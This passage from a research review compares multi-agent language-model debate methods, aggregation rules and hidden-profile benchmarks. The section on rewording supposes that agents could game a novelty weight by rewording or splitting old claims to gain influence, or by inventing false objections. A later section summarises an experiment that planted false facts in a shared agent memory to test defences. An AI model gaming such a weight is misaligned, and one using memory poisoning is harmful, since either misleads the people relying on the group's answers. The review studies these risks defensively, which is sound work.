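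Giovannelli and Kent designed CHAL for topics on which better reasoning could in principle defeat any position, so their experiments do not measure whether debate leads to true answers. They found that the adjudicator's values determined the overall direction of the debates. On a factual question, an adjudicator with that much influence would help the group only if it recognized good objections more reliably than the agents did.

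### Testing a suspicion against observations

A checker is more trustworthy if it can look something up instead of judging how an argument sounds. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for single agents that operate software on a user's behalf. The method, BlackSwan, intervenes before any action that would change the user's data.

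Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among those who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list but misses one guest's message cancelling. BlackSwan first has the agent state what the action should achieve. The agent then lists specific ways the action could be wrong, such as including a guest who did not come, and ties each suspicion to the part of the program it would affect. It searches for evidence only after making this list, using steps that change nothing, and must mark every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or unresolved. A single confirmed suspicion stops the action, but unresolved ones do not.

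Listing concerns before checking them matters because, as Oh and colleagues note, a model that does both at once tends to raise only concerns that seem easy to settle. Fixing the list first also prevents the model from dropping a concern without mention when the evidence looks awkward.

Agents using BlackSwan completed 84.7% of the 417 harder tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and office applications. ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence in favor of an action, completed 63.5% when Oh and colleagues ran it and 69.8% in its original publication. With the model's extended reasoning off, BlackSwan completed 81.5% and ACCORD 55.0%. Both methods can inspect the same applications, so the gap suggests that searching for objections finds errors that searching for confirmation misses. Differences in the methods' prompts and stages may also explain part of the gap.

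The experiment has no peers, majority or novelty score, so it supports only the checking step, not the weight as a whole. That step is easy to apply to the cube problem, where an agent can suspect that a pair of faces is missing and then find that 7 × 11 is not 1001. It is harder to apply to an obscure question of fact that the agents cannot look up. A group that ignored every unresolved suspicion, as BlackSwan does, would avoid many invented objections but would also lose the sound ones that nobody could test.

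### Why new material did not go with correct answers

The main evidence against novelty weighting comes from a claim-checking panel that Ji tested, measuring how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything in the first round. Across about 61,000 arguments, the median novelty was 0.068, and 95% scored below about 0.35. ARGORA's threshold corresponds to a novelty of 0.3, so if the two scales match, its filter would remove nearly all of these arguments. A novelty weight would then barely change the group's confidence after the first round.

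The agents had little to add because they were copies of one model and had read the same evidence. They could point out details others had overlooked but could not introduce a new source. Ji concludes that discussion mainly shifted how readily the panel accepted or rejected claims. Agents that each hold different facts have more to tell one another.

Reading the first round can be useful even when the second adds little new. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, agents that could see the previous round were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% when Ji hid it. Each agent's first argument was new to the other two, even if their replies mostly repeated it. A program that measures novelty against the whole discussion should therefore make sure that every agent has read a claim before discounting it.

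The negative correlation between informativeness and correctness is more awkward, although it accounts for only about 4% of the variation. It could arise if, as Ji suggests, agents add more new material on difficult questions. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and agents are right on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, whether or not they say anything new. If 10% of explanations on easy questions and 50% on hard ones contain new material, agents will be right in 65% of the cases with new material and 79% of the rest, even though the new material makes no difference to whether they are right.

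To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare new and repeated arguments about the same question. Without that comparison, the correlation may understate or overstate the harm of weighting novelty alone. It is weaker evidence about a weight that includes validity, because no objection in Ji's panel had to pass a separate validity check. The explanations that stayed closer to the evidence were slightly more often correct (a correlation of 0.156), which is the direction we would expect if a validity score were useful.

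The agents' own confidence would not work as that score. Agents that reported a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those that reported between 0.6 and 0.7.

### Rewording and invented objections

A novelty weight also lets agents gain influence without contributing anything. An agent could restate the argument for 18 by saying that the factors of 77 yield the two sums, or split one old claim into several small ones that each look unfamiliar. Comparing claims by what they imply should catch more of this than comparing their wording. The program can discard a new claim that follows from an earlier one, and if a new claim implies an earlier one and adds something, only the addition should count. Designers could measure the filter's errors by having another model reword old claims and counting how many pass, and by counting how many new claims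 the filter wrongly removes.

The more false objections agents invent, the more likely the checker is to uphold at least one. Suppose it wrongly upholds 10% of false objections, and its errors are independent. The chance that it upholds at least one is 41% with five false objections to a correct answer and 65% with ten. If one upheld objection is enough to overturn the answer, rewarding agents for raising more objections makes correct answers less safe. BlackSwan runs the same risk when one confirmed suspicion stops an action, though an agent that stops by mistake can propose the action again. A group could reduce the risk by capping the number of objections or by requiring stronger evidence as the number grows.

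A validity check can favor falsehoods that sound familiar. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) gave debating agents a shared memory and planted false facts in it. One of their defenses scored each fact by how well it fitted what the memory already contained. The planted facts always named things already in the memory, but only 53% of the correct answers did, so the defense rated the planted facts above true statements that appeared for the first time. Such a check would counteract a novelty weight, because it would mark down the unfamiliar claims that the weight is meant to favor.

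Khan and colleagues got much better results from another change, which was to pass conflicting facts to the agents. Most shared memories return only the winning fact, so the agents never learn that there was a dispute. The change raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missing answers, by 0.34. It also reduced the number of cases in which the planted facts succeeded from 22 of 122 to 7, at the same cost. This is a reason for a novelty filter to delete duplicates but keep contradictions, even before anyone knows which side is right.

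### No trial of the exact rule

A limited search found no controlled trial that weighted new objections above confirmations while holding everything else constant. The experiments with ARGORA, BlackSwan and shared memory test parts of such a rule, but each also changes other things.

*Hear Both Sides* (2026) describes the design closest to novelty weighting. If two agents answer A and one answers B, the program shows each agent that holds A only the response for B, because another A would be redundant. The agent that holds B sees all three responses. This changes what agents read, but not how much a message counts in the group's decision. It also favors the minority whether or not it is right. If four out of five agents are correct, those four would each see only the fifth agent's mistake.

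*Remember and Reweight* (2026) adjusts a message's influence by how often its sender was right in similar earlier debates, not by how novel the message is. A confirmation from a reliable peer can therefore outweigh a new objection from an unreliable one.

Researchers could test novelty weighting directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would record a set of discussions, have a checker score every claim once, and then compute the group's answer from the same transcripts under four rules: equal weights, novelty alone, validity alone, and novelty multiplied by validity. Comparing the last two would show whether novelty improves answers once claims are checked for validity. The questions would have to include some where the opening majority is right and some where it is wrong. A second experiment would need live discussions, because agents may argue differently once they know that new objections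 count for more.

The test would also have to be large. If the rule changed 4% of the group's answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, researchers would need about 1,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 68 answers would change in such a test, compared with 12 to 31 in each of Jin and colleagues' seven GPT-4o-mini comparisons.

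## What happens when each agent holds facts the others lack?

In most of the experiments so far, every agent had the same question and the same evidence, so a message could add only a new inference. If the evidence is divided among the agents, a message can also add a fact that the others lack. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the standard test of this situation, the hidden profile, in 1985. Mansuri and colleagues' hiring task is an example.

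### A hidden profile in numbers

Suppose that three agents have to choose the best of three job candidates, and that each strength counts +1 and each weakness −1.

| Candidate | Facts all agents have | Private facts per agent | One agent's total | Total of all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 weaknesses | 2 strengths | −1 | +3 |
| B | 3 strengths | 2 weaknesses | +1 | −3 |
| C | 2 strengths, 2 weaknesses | none | 0 | 0 |

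The numbers for A and B come from an example in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*. Every agent prefers B, the worst candidate, so the opening vote is unanimous and wrong. Weighting the votes doesn't help, because they all favor the same option. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people who each know the same two incriminating facts about a suspect and one exonerating fact that the others don't know. Each would vote to convict, so any weighted sum of their votes also favors conviction, although the group holds three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

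If one agent in the hiring example repeats B's three strengths, its peers learn nothing because they have already counted those facts, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the agent instead reveals its four private facts, each of its two peers counts +1 for A and −1 for B, and A wins the next vote by two to one.

### How human groups do

Human groups usually fail to exchange the facts that only some members hold. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. As *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when every member had all of them. Larger groups spent a greater share of their discussion on facts that everyone knew.

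One possible explanation is that people disagree about what makes a good candidate. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes tested this in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by giving each characteristic a numerical rating and paying participants for choosing the best option. The groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing.

Sharing every fact might not be enough for people, either. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that individuals judged information by how well it fitted their existing preference, and that most people whose own information was misleading failed to find the right answer.

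### HiddenBench

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 write 200 more. To check the 200, they ran each one ten times with GPT-4.1 agents that had all the facts and ten times with agents that had only their own share, without any discussion. They kept the 57 tasks that agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their share.

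In one of the handwritten tasks, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

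The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. North Hill remains, because it also has a driveway. No single private fact settles the question, so an agent may not realize that its own fact matters. A program that scored each new fact separately could also give all four too little weight.

Across 15 models, agents that each had only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion. Li and colleagues also tested 24 groups of four people on the three handwritten tasks. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% to 38.5% with discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

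These models date from 2025 or earlier, but a newer one shows a similar gap. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report in *Consilience* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.1% on HiddenBench after discussion and 95.4% when given all the facts. The HiddenBench prompt may account for some of the failures, because it limits each message to one or two sentences and doesn't mention that other agents have different facts.

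### Agents can use the facts but rarely share them

A group could fail because its agents don't share their facts or because they can't combine them. Li and colleagues separated these explanations on 18 of the tasks. In one condition, the program added everything each agent knew to that agent's first message. In another, an extra agent summarized the disclosed facts after each round.

They also tried a short protocol with two stages. In the first, which lasts two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading answer may be wrong. In the second, each agent summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes.

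| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two-stage protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Full disclosure in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Agents that received all the facts usually combined them correctly, so the main problem was sharing them. The models seem to differ here from the people Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested. But the table probably exaggerates the gains, because its baselines are unusually low. Elsewhere in the same study, GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the tasks for four agents, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on all 65 tasks.

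The two-stage protocol comes closest of these procedures to favoring new objections over confirmations. Agents are asked for facts and objections at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two requests.

Asking the agents to be open helped less. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 23.3% of the time by default, 36.7% when the prompt told them that their facts might differ, and 46.7% when it told them to share everything. Longer discussions did not reliably improve accuracy, which was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20.

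Instructing agents to dissent had opposite effects on different models. One adversarial agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% and lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Dissent may lead agents to share facts they would otherwise leave out, but disrupt a group that already shares its facts. Among people, *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but warned that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger.

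### Following single facts through a discussion

Facts can also disappear after an agent has shared them. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured this with a method called DelibTrace. GPT-5 splits the background of an issue into short, self-contained facts, merges duplicates, and marks a fact as critical if omitting it could change how someone judges the issue. Each agent receives some of the facts and an initial position, yes or no. After each of three rounds, a language model records the facts and position in each agent's message.

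The test covered 1,044 news issues and 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit on which human judges had disagreed. When every GPT-4.1 agent read all its peers' messages on the news issues, the share of critical facts that appeared in at least one message fell to 65.9% after one round, 43.5% after two and 32.2% after three. Across all models and arrangements, groups lost about 22% to 72% of the critical facts. Interaction caused much of the loss, since GPT-4.1 agents that wrote for three rounds without reading one another's messages lost only 19.2%.

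Wan and colleagues also report that individual agents lost 60% to 85% of their critical facts, but that figure is misleading. They measure retention by dividing the number of facts that appear in both the agent's initial set and its latest message by the number that appear in either. An agent that keeps its four original facts and learns four more from its peers scores 4/8, so it appears to have lost half its facts. The group figure doesn't count learning from peers as loss.

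Meanwhile, Wan and colleagues found that the agents' positions converged. Entropy, which is highest when the group is evenly split between yes and no and zero when it is unanimous, fell from round to round. In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer that the underlying model gave when asked directly, without discussion.

Giving agents a "stubborn" persona kept their positions much more varied but barely changed how many facts stayed in the discussion. This is a serious weakness of anti-conformity instructions when a group is meant to pool evidence, because the agents keep disagreeing while they have fewer and fewer facts to draw on.

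Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini-3 and Qwen-3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts. When all agents read one another, single-model groups kept 32.2% with GPT-4.1, 64.8% with Gemini-3 and 71.5% with Qwen-3.5, an average of 56.2%. Most of the apparent benefit of mixing could therefore come from including two models that preserve facts better than GPT-4.1.

A fact may still influence an agent after it disappears from the agent's messages, and some shortening of messages is useful. To check for harm, Wan and colleagues chose moral dilemmas with clearer answers that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the agents judged 19.2% of them incorrectly. Some of these errors might have occurred without discussion, since a model's answers vary between identical calls.

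### Consilience asks for what is missing

Consilience, the system that Babu and colleagues propose, tries to draw out private facts by choosing which agent speaks next and what to ask it. It doesn't change how much each agent's vote counts.

Before each message, every agent reports how probable it considers each answer. The program averages these beliefs and calculates six quantities: the group's uncertainty, the disagreement among agents, how repetitive the last message was, how much new and relevant evidence it added (G), the length of the discussion, and a score for premature consensus. Early in a discussion, if the average belief in the leading answer (p) is above 0.70 and G is below 0.30, the premature consensus score is p(1 − G). For example, if the group puts 80% on candidate B after a message with a G of 0.1, the score is 0.72.

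A controller then picks one of four requests. Its simplest version uses fixed thresholds:

- **Challenge.** If the group is confident but recent evidence is weak, the agent whose belief differs most from the average has to test the leading answer.
- **Clarify.** If disagreement is high, the agent furthest from the average explains the evidence behind its view.
- **Seek evidence.** If the discussion has become repetitive or uninformative, the agent that has spoken least provides one new fact.
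- **Route.** In all other cases, the agent that has spoken least gives brief evidence for or against an option.

The program checks the controller's choice by simulating all four requests from the current point in the discussion. It combines the six quantities into a loss J, which falls when a message adds evidence and rises with uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, length and premature consensus. A request's regret is its J minus the lowest J among the four.

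The system sets a limit on regret by recording the controller's regret in n earlier discussions that reached the same round and taking the k-th smallest value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 49 discussions and α = 0.1, the limit is the 45th smallest regret. In a new discussion of the same kind, the regret of the controller's choice then has at least a 90% chance of staying within this limit. If it exceeds the limit, the program replaces the choice with the request that has the least regret.

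This guarantee concerns J in a single round. Babu and colleagues point out that it doesn't ensure that a lower J brings the group closer to the truth or that the final answer is correct.

### Where the gain comes from

On HiddenBench, Consilience with fixed thresholds averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. Agents that had all the facts but voted without discussion averaged 70%. Discussion can outperform full information because a model can overlook a fact in a long list that it would notice when a peer brings it up.

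Calibration contributed little to this result, since the same 12 models averaged about 82% with the same controller and no calibration. The requests matter more. Two of the four, "route" and "seek evidence", ask the quietest agent for facts. Removing "route" lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on average across controllers, and removing "seek evidence" lowered it by 3.8. These numbers may understate how much asking for facts helps, because when one of these requests is removed, the controller can still use the other. Removing "challenge" lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and removing "clarify" made no difference on average.

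Babu and colleagues did not compare their system with a fixed schedule that asks each agent for a new fact in turn. The two-stage protocol in HiddenBench is close to such a schedule and reached 73% to 80% with three other models, so a much simpler method might provide most of the benefit.

The advantage was smaller on travel-planning tasks in which agents held private preferences about four publicly described trips. The threshold controller averaged 65%, discussion in a fixed order 50%, and full information without discussion 37%.

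### Divided facts without a misleading majority

Hidden profiles are difficult because the facts are divided among the agents and the shared facts favor the wrong answer. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested groups with divided facts but did not select the shared ones to mislead. In their menu tasks, two agents each know part of the ingredient stock and part of the guests' preferences, given either as numbers or partly as written descriptions. In the allocation tasks, a leader and two workers, each with private resources, divide ten jobs among themselves.

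The benchmark contains 180 tasks. Each decision receives a percentage of the best possible score, and a plan that breaks a constraint receives zero. The table compares discussion among the agents to a single agent that has all their information. It covers three of the seven models, without outside tools.

| Model | Menu, numbers: group / single | Menu, descriptions: group / single | Allocation: group / single |
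|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |

GPT-4.1-mini planned menus almost perfectly when it had all the numbers, but rarely did so when two copies had to exchange them. So pooling facts is hard for some models even without a wrong majority to resist. GPT-5.1 pooled the numbers with almost no loss. On the menus with written descriptions, it reached a valid decision only 60% of the time, but those decisions earned about 93% of the maximum on average.

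Groups that discussed the task sometimes beat the single agent. When GPT-4.1-mini had access to a calculator and a solver for the allocation tasks, its groups scored 68.0 and the single agent scored 44.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that discussion lets agents notice and correct errors. The groups also broke constraints less often, and 80% of their plans were valid, compared with 48% of the single agent's.

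### How far the result carries

Hidden profiles are the clearest case for favoring new information over agreement, because a private fact can change the answer and repeating a shared one adds no evidence. The facts are also true by design, so a program can reward new ones without checking them. Even here, the successful methods made agents reveal what they knew rather than giving new messages a larger weight in the vote. Once agents had all the facts, they usually agreed on the right answer.

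HiddenBench's tasks also favor any method that overturns the first majority. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if agents initially failed it, so the benchmark hardly tests whether a method preserves a correct majority. On a task with three options and a wrong opening majority, a program that rejected the majority's answer and chose at random between the other two would be right half the time, whereas the models averaged 30.1% after discussion. A fairer test would include tasks in which the shared facts favor the right option and some private facts misleadingly count against it.

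The case for rewarding novelty is weaker when all agents have the same material. An agent that says something new may still have caught an oversight, such as the missing 13 in the cube problem, but it may also have made a mistaken inference, so rewarding novelty is no longer safe without a validity check.

Asking quiet agents for evidence before the group settles on an answer is the practice that carries over best. It should help most where agents have searched different sources, read different documents or used different tools, because each is then likely to know something the others don't. The group would still need to check the facts, since a real source can be wrong, and to ask agents for evidence against their own answers, because the reasoning models in Mansuri and colleagues' hiring task mostly shared clues that supported their own answers.

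## Can the decision rule recover a correct minority?

A discussion can end with the correct answer still in the minority, as when two agents in the cube example still answer 31 and a majority vote returns 18. A different decision rule could return 31 without changing the discussion, but it would need something other than the vote count to indicate that 31 is more likely to be right.

Majorities are often right, so a useful rule should override the majority only when the minority is more likely to be right.

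### Scoring the whole record of answers

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, replace the final vote with a score that covers every answer given during the debate. Each agent's first answer earns 20 points. In debate round k, the points depend on what the agent does:

- If it keeps its answer, that answer gains 20/(k + 1) points.
- If it switches, the old answer loses 25/(k + 1) points and the new one gains 30/(k + 1).

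The answer with the most points wins, and a random draw settles ties. Because Cui and colleagues also tell the agents to resist conformity, they treat a change of answer as a sign that the agent found a better one. Later rounds count for less because agents have read more of their peers' messages and are more likely to conform.

Suppose four of five agents first answer 31 and one answers 18. After one round, two of the four switch to 18. The answer 18 wins the final vote three to two, but the score gives a different result.

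| Source of points | 31 | 18 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 4 × 20 = 80 | 1 × 20 = 20 |
| Agents that keep their answer | 2 × 10 = 20 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Agents that switch | 2 × (−12.5) = −25 | 2 × 15 = 30 |
| Total | 75 | 60 |

In this example, the final minority wins and is right. But the arithmetic would be the same if four agents started with 18 and two of them then found the missing 13. In that case the final majority would be correct and would lose by 75 to 60.

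With two answers and one round of debate, the formula simplifies. Let m₀ be one answer's lead in votes before the debate and m₁ its lead afterwards. Its lead in points is then

11.25·m₀ + 18.75·m₁.

The score is therefore a weighted vote over both sets of answers. A final minority can win only if it started with a majority, and its early lead must be more than 5/3 of its final deficit. With two rounds, the three sets of answers have weights of 11.25, 12.9 and 12.5, which is close to an equal vote over all of them. The method can protect an early majority from later conformity, but an answer that trails throughout can't win with one round or two. For example, if two agents answer 31 throughout and three answer 18, the score after one round is 90 to 60 in favor of 18.

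### The score helped more than the prompt

The anti-conformity prompt includes a warning that malicious peers may spread wrong answers. Each agent must set out its own reasoning, identify specific errors in its peers' reasoning, check whether it made the same errors, and then say whether it will change its answer. It must not adopt an answer because most peers hold it, and it must keep its own answer if it can't tell for certain whether its peers are right.

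Cui and colleagues tested the prompt and the score separately and together. Most of their groups had four agents and combined Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The eight test sets covered subjects including mathematics, logic and cryptography, with 80 questions from each of the six larger sets. The table gives average accuracy, but the two-round column leaves out two sets of hard competition problems, so it is not comparable with the one-round column.

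| Prompt and decision rule | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, majority vote | 54.1% | 62.7% |
| Anti-conformity prompt, majority vote | 55.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary prompt, score | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Anti-conformity prompt, score | 64.4% | 70.4% |

The score added between 6.5 and 8.7 points, depending on the prompt and the number of rounds. The prompt added at most 3.0 points, and it made no difference with a majority vote after two rounds. These figures come from the preprint. The conference version, *Free-MAD* (2026), also claims a significant improvement across eight test sets.

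Part of the score's advantage may come from weaknesses in the comparison. Four agents can split two to two, and Cui and colleagues note that existing systems then pick an answer at random or take the first one. The score can use the agents' earlier answers to break the tie. The experiment also doesn't test a vote on the agents' first answers. Because the score counts those answers, some of its gain may come only from undoing harm done by the debate, especially in groups where a weak model could mislead a strong one.

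Cui and colleagues warn that discouraging conformity can make agents stubborn and less accurate on relatively simple tasks. They offer a second version of the method, which keeps the score but uses the ordinary prompt, and recommend choosing between the two versions based on the task. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, they found that weaker models told to resist their peers failed to switch to correct reasoning. After two rounds, the second version was slightly ahead on these problems, by 66.3% to 65.0%.

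One of their transcripts shows how the prompt can produce false objections. The agents had to decode "HQFUBSWHG ZRUG" by moving each letter back three places, which gives "ENCRYPTED WORD". With the ordinary prompt, the agent agreed with its peers on this answer. With the anti-conformity prompt, it objected to a peer's correct answer, claiming that the second word was a mistake and that "ZRUG" also stood for "ENCRYPTED".

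### Learning when to overturn a two-to-one vote

A decision rule can also use how the agents argued. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered 1,754 questions from six test sets alone, then debated for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the minority was right on 175 of these (25.5%).

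The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. A perfect rule for the split votes would have raised this to 84.3%, so a better rule could have gained at most 10.0 points. Even the perfect rule would have left about 276 of the majority's 451 errors, because no lone dissenter had the correct answer to those questions.

By He and colleagues' count, always siding with the minority would have corrected 175 answers and made 511 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 19.2 points. Accuracy would have fallen even on CommonsenseQA, where the minority did best, because the minority was right in only 47.0% of the splits there. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the minority was right in 14.0% of splits.

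Minority Sentinel is a small program that estimates, for each split vote, the probability that the minority is right. It uses 22 measurements of the debate:

- Ten describe how the agents argued. They include how often agents changed their answers, whether the dissenter held the same position throughout, how often each side brought up new arguments, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received.
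- Four describe the votes, such as the number of different answers at the start and at the end.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which reads the debate without knowing the correct answer. It rates each side's reasoning from 1 to 5, looks for logical gaps, and counts agents that switched without giving a substantive reason.

He and colleagues combined these measurements using LightGBM, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained it on four fifths of the split votes, used it to predict the remaining fifth, and rotated the fifths until every split vote had a prediction. The program chooses the minority answer only if the estimated probability exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.60 for school mathematics to 0.94 for WinoGrande.

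| Rule for split votes | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers made wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| GPT-4o's reasoning scores alone | 7 | 3 | +0.23 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |

Minority Sentinel overturned only 48 of the 686 majorities, but 39 of those reversals (81%) were correct. Eleven of the 39 were in school mathematics, where it made no wrong reversals. The gain of 1.71 points is probably an overestimate, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test set using the same predictions they scored. The best single threshold for all six sets gained 1.08 points, and the counts are so small that the gains may not be statistically significant.

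### Why the language model judge lost accuracy

The judge in this comparison was GPT-4o, which read the full debate and chose a side. He and colleagues attribute its failure to blind spots that it shares with the debating models. The counts also fit the simpler explanation that it overturned the majority too readily. Its reversals were right 42.7% of the time, compared with 25.5% if it had picked splits at random. It had some ability to identify correct minorities, but it also sided with many that were more likely to be wrong.

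Minority Sentinel had labeled training examples and a threshold tuned to prevent such reversals, while the judge had neither. A fairer comparison would use a judge that reported its confidence and had a threshold tuned in the same way. Minority Sentinel did not depend much on GPT-4o's assessments, since without them it still corrected 32 answers and made 7 correct answers wrong.

The decision trees most often used the number of endorsements each side received and the difference between those numbers, followed by GPT-4o's count of unreasoned switches and its comparison of the two sides' reasoning. No measurement of new arguments was among these top five. Novelty may still have been useful, because trees have fewer opportunities to split on a yes-or-no measurement than on a count, but the ranking doesn't support a rule that relies on novelty alone.

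Telling an agent to resist the majority may also make its dissent weaker evidence that the majority is wrong. He et al. instructed GPT-4o-mini to be a "Rigorous Auditor" that resists conformity, and it was the dissenter in six of the nine wrong reversals.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Some rules ignore the arguments and compare an answer's actual support with its expected support. The best known is the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy introduced in 2017. It chooses the answer that receives more votes than people predicted.

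Suppose that 100 people say whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and each also predicts how many will say yes. (The numbers are invented, and the capital is Canberra.) Sixty say yes and expect 90% to agree with them. Forty say no, but they know that the mistake is common and expect 70% to say yes. On average, the group predicts that 18% will say no. Because 40% actually do, more than predicted, the rule picks "no" even though it lost the vote. The rule works here because the people who know the answer also know that others tend to get it wrong.

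Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to language models. They estimated the models' predictions from how often each pair of models agreed across a large set of questions, rather than asking the models for them. This version of the rule did worse than a majority vote, and their four-agent example shows why.

In a group of four agents, two are always right and two guess between two options. On one question, the reliable agents say A and both guessers say B, so the vote is tied. The reliable agents always agree with each other, and every other pair agrees half the time. The rule predicts each agent's vote by averaging over the other three. For a reliable agent, the other reliable agent's answer implies a vote for A with probability 1 and each guesser's answer implies one with probability ½, so the average is ⅔. For a guesser, all three probabilities are ½, so the average is ½. The predicted number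 of votes for A is therefore ⅔ + ⅔ + ½ + ½, or about 2.33. A received only two, so the rule wrongly picks B, because it discounts the reliable agents' agreement as predictable.

Ai and colleagues propose reversing the prediction with an "inverse surprising popularity" rule, which compares A's votes with the number expected if each agent used for the prediction had given the other answer. This lowers the expected vote of each reliable agent to ⅓ and leaves the guessers at ½, for a total of 1.67. A wins because it received two votes, more than expected.

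They prove that the correct answer's average lead over its expected support is at least as large under the inverse rule as under a majority vote, and at least as large under a majority vote as under the original rule. A larger average lead does not always mean more correct decisions, but accuracy followed the same order in a simulation. With four agents that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, the original rule was right 79.9% of the time, the majority vote 85.1% and the inverse rule 90.5%.

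The main proof assumes that agents' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Two agents that often agree must then both be fairly accurate, so their agreement deserves extra credit. If they agree because they share misconceptions, the inverse rule can give that credit to their errors. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to some cases without this assumption, but the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured are a reason to test the rule on each new group of models.

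The original rule performed poorly, but it might still work if models predicted their peers' answers directly. In the Sydney example, the people who answered "no" knew something about that particular question, and agreement rates averaged over thousands of questions do not capture that kind of knowledge.

### Weighting agents without an answer key

For independent agents of known accuracy, Ai and colleagues extend the optimal voting weights from two options to K. An agent that is right with probability x gets the weight

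ln[(K − 1)·x / (1 − x)].

Weighting votes by accuracy can let a minority of one win. On a two-option question, an agent that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and outvotes two agents that are each right 70% of the time, whose weights add up to 1.69. With four options, the first agent's weight rises to 3.30, but the other two total 3.89 and win. The formula assumes that errors spread evenly over the wrong options, so two agents are less likely to choose the same wrong answer when there are more options.

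Ai and colleagues offer two ways to estimate accuracy without an answer key. The first finds the accuracies that best reproduce how often the agents agree. If three agents answer two-option questions with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, the most accurate agent should agree with each of the others in 66% of cases, and those two should agree with each other in 58%. A program can estimate the accuracies from these agreement rates. The second method treats the inverse rule's choices as a provisional answer key and grades every agent against it.

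Both methods estimate an agent's reliability largely from how often it agrees with the others. An agent that is often alone and correct will therefore look unreliable, so the weights can recover a correct minority on a given question only if its members usually agree with the group on other questions.

The table shows results for one group of four models, including GPT-4o and Phi-4. The UltraFeedback task is to choose the preferable of two responses, and the ARMMAN task is to predict which women will drop out of a telephone program on maternal health.

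| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Inverse surprising popularity | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Estimated optimal weights | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The estimated weights beat the vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On MMLU, they still did worse than the best single model, though a designer without an answer key would not know which model that was. Across 16 combinations of models, accuracy improved by 0.5 to 14.2 points, and some of the large gains were for groups of weak models.

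Ai and colleagues come closest to testing recovery from a shared error with the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The majority vote was right on 17.2% of these, the inverse rule on 18.7%, and the estimated weights on 24.8%, which still left about three quarters of the answers wrong.

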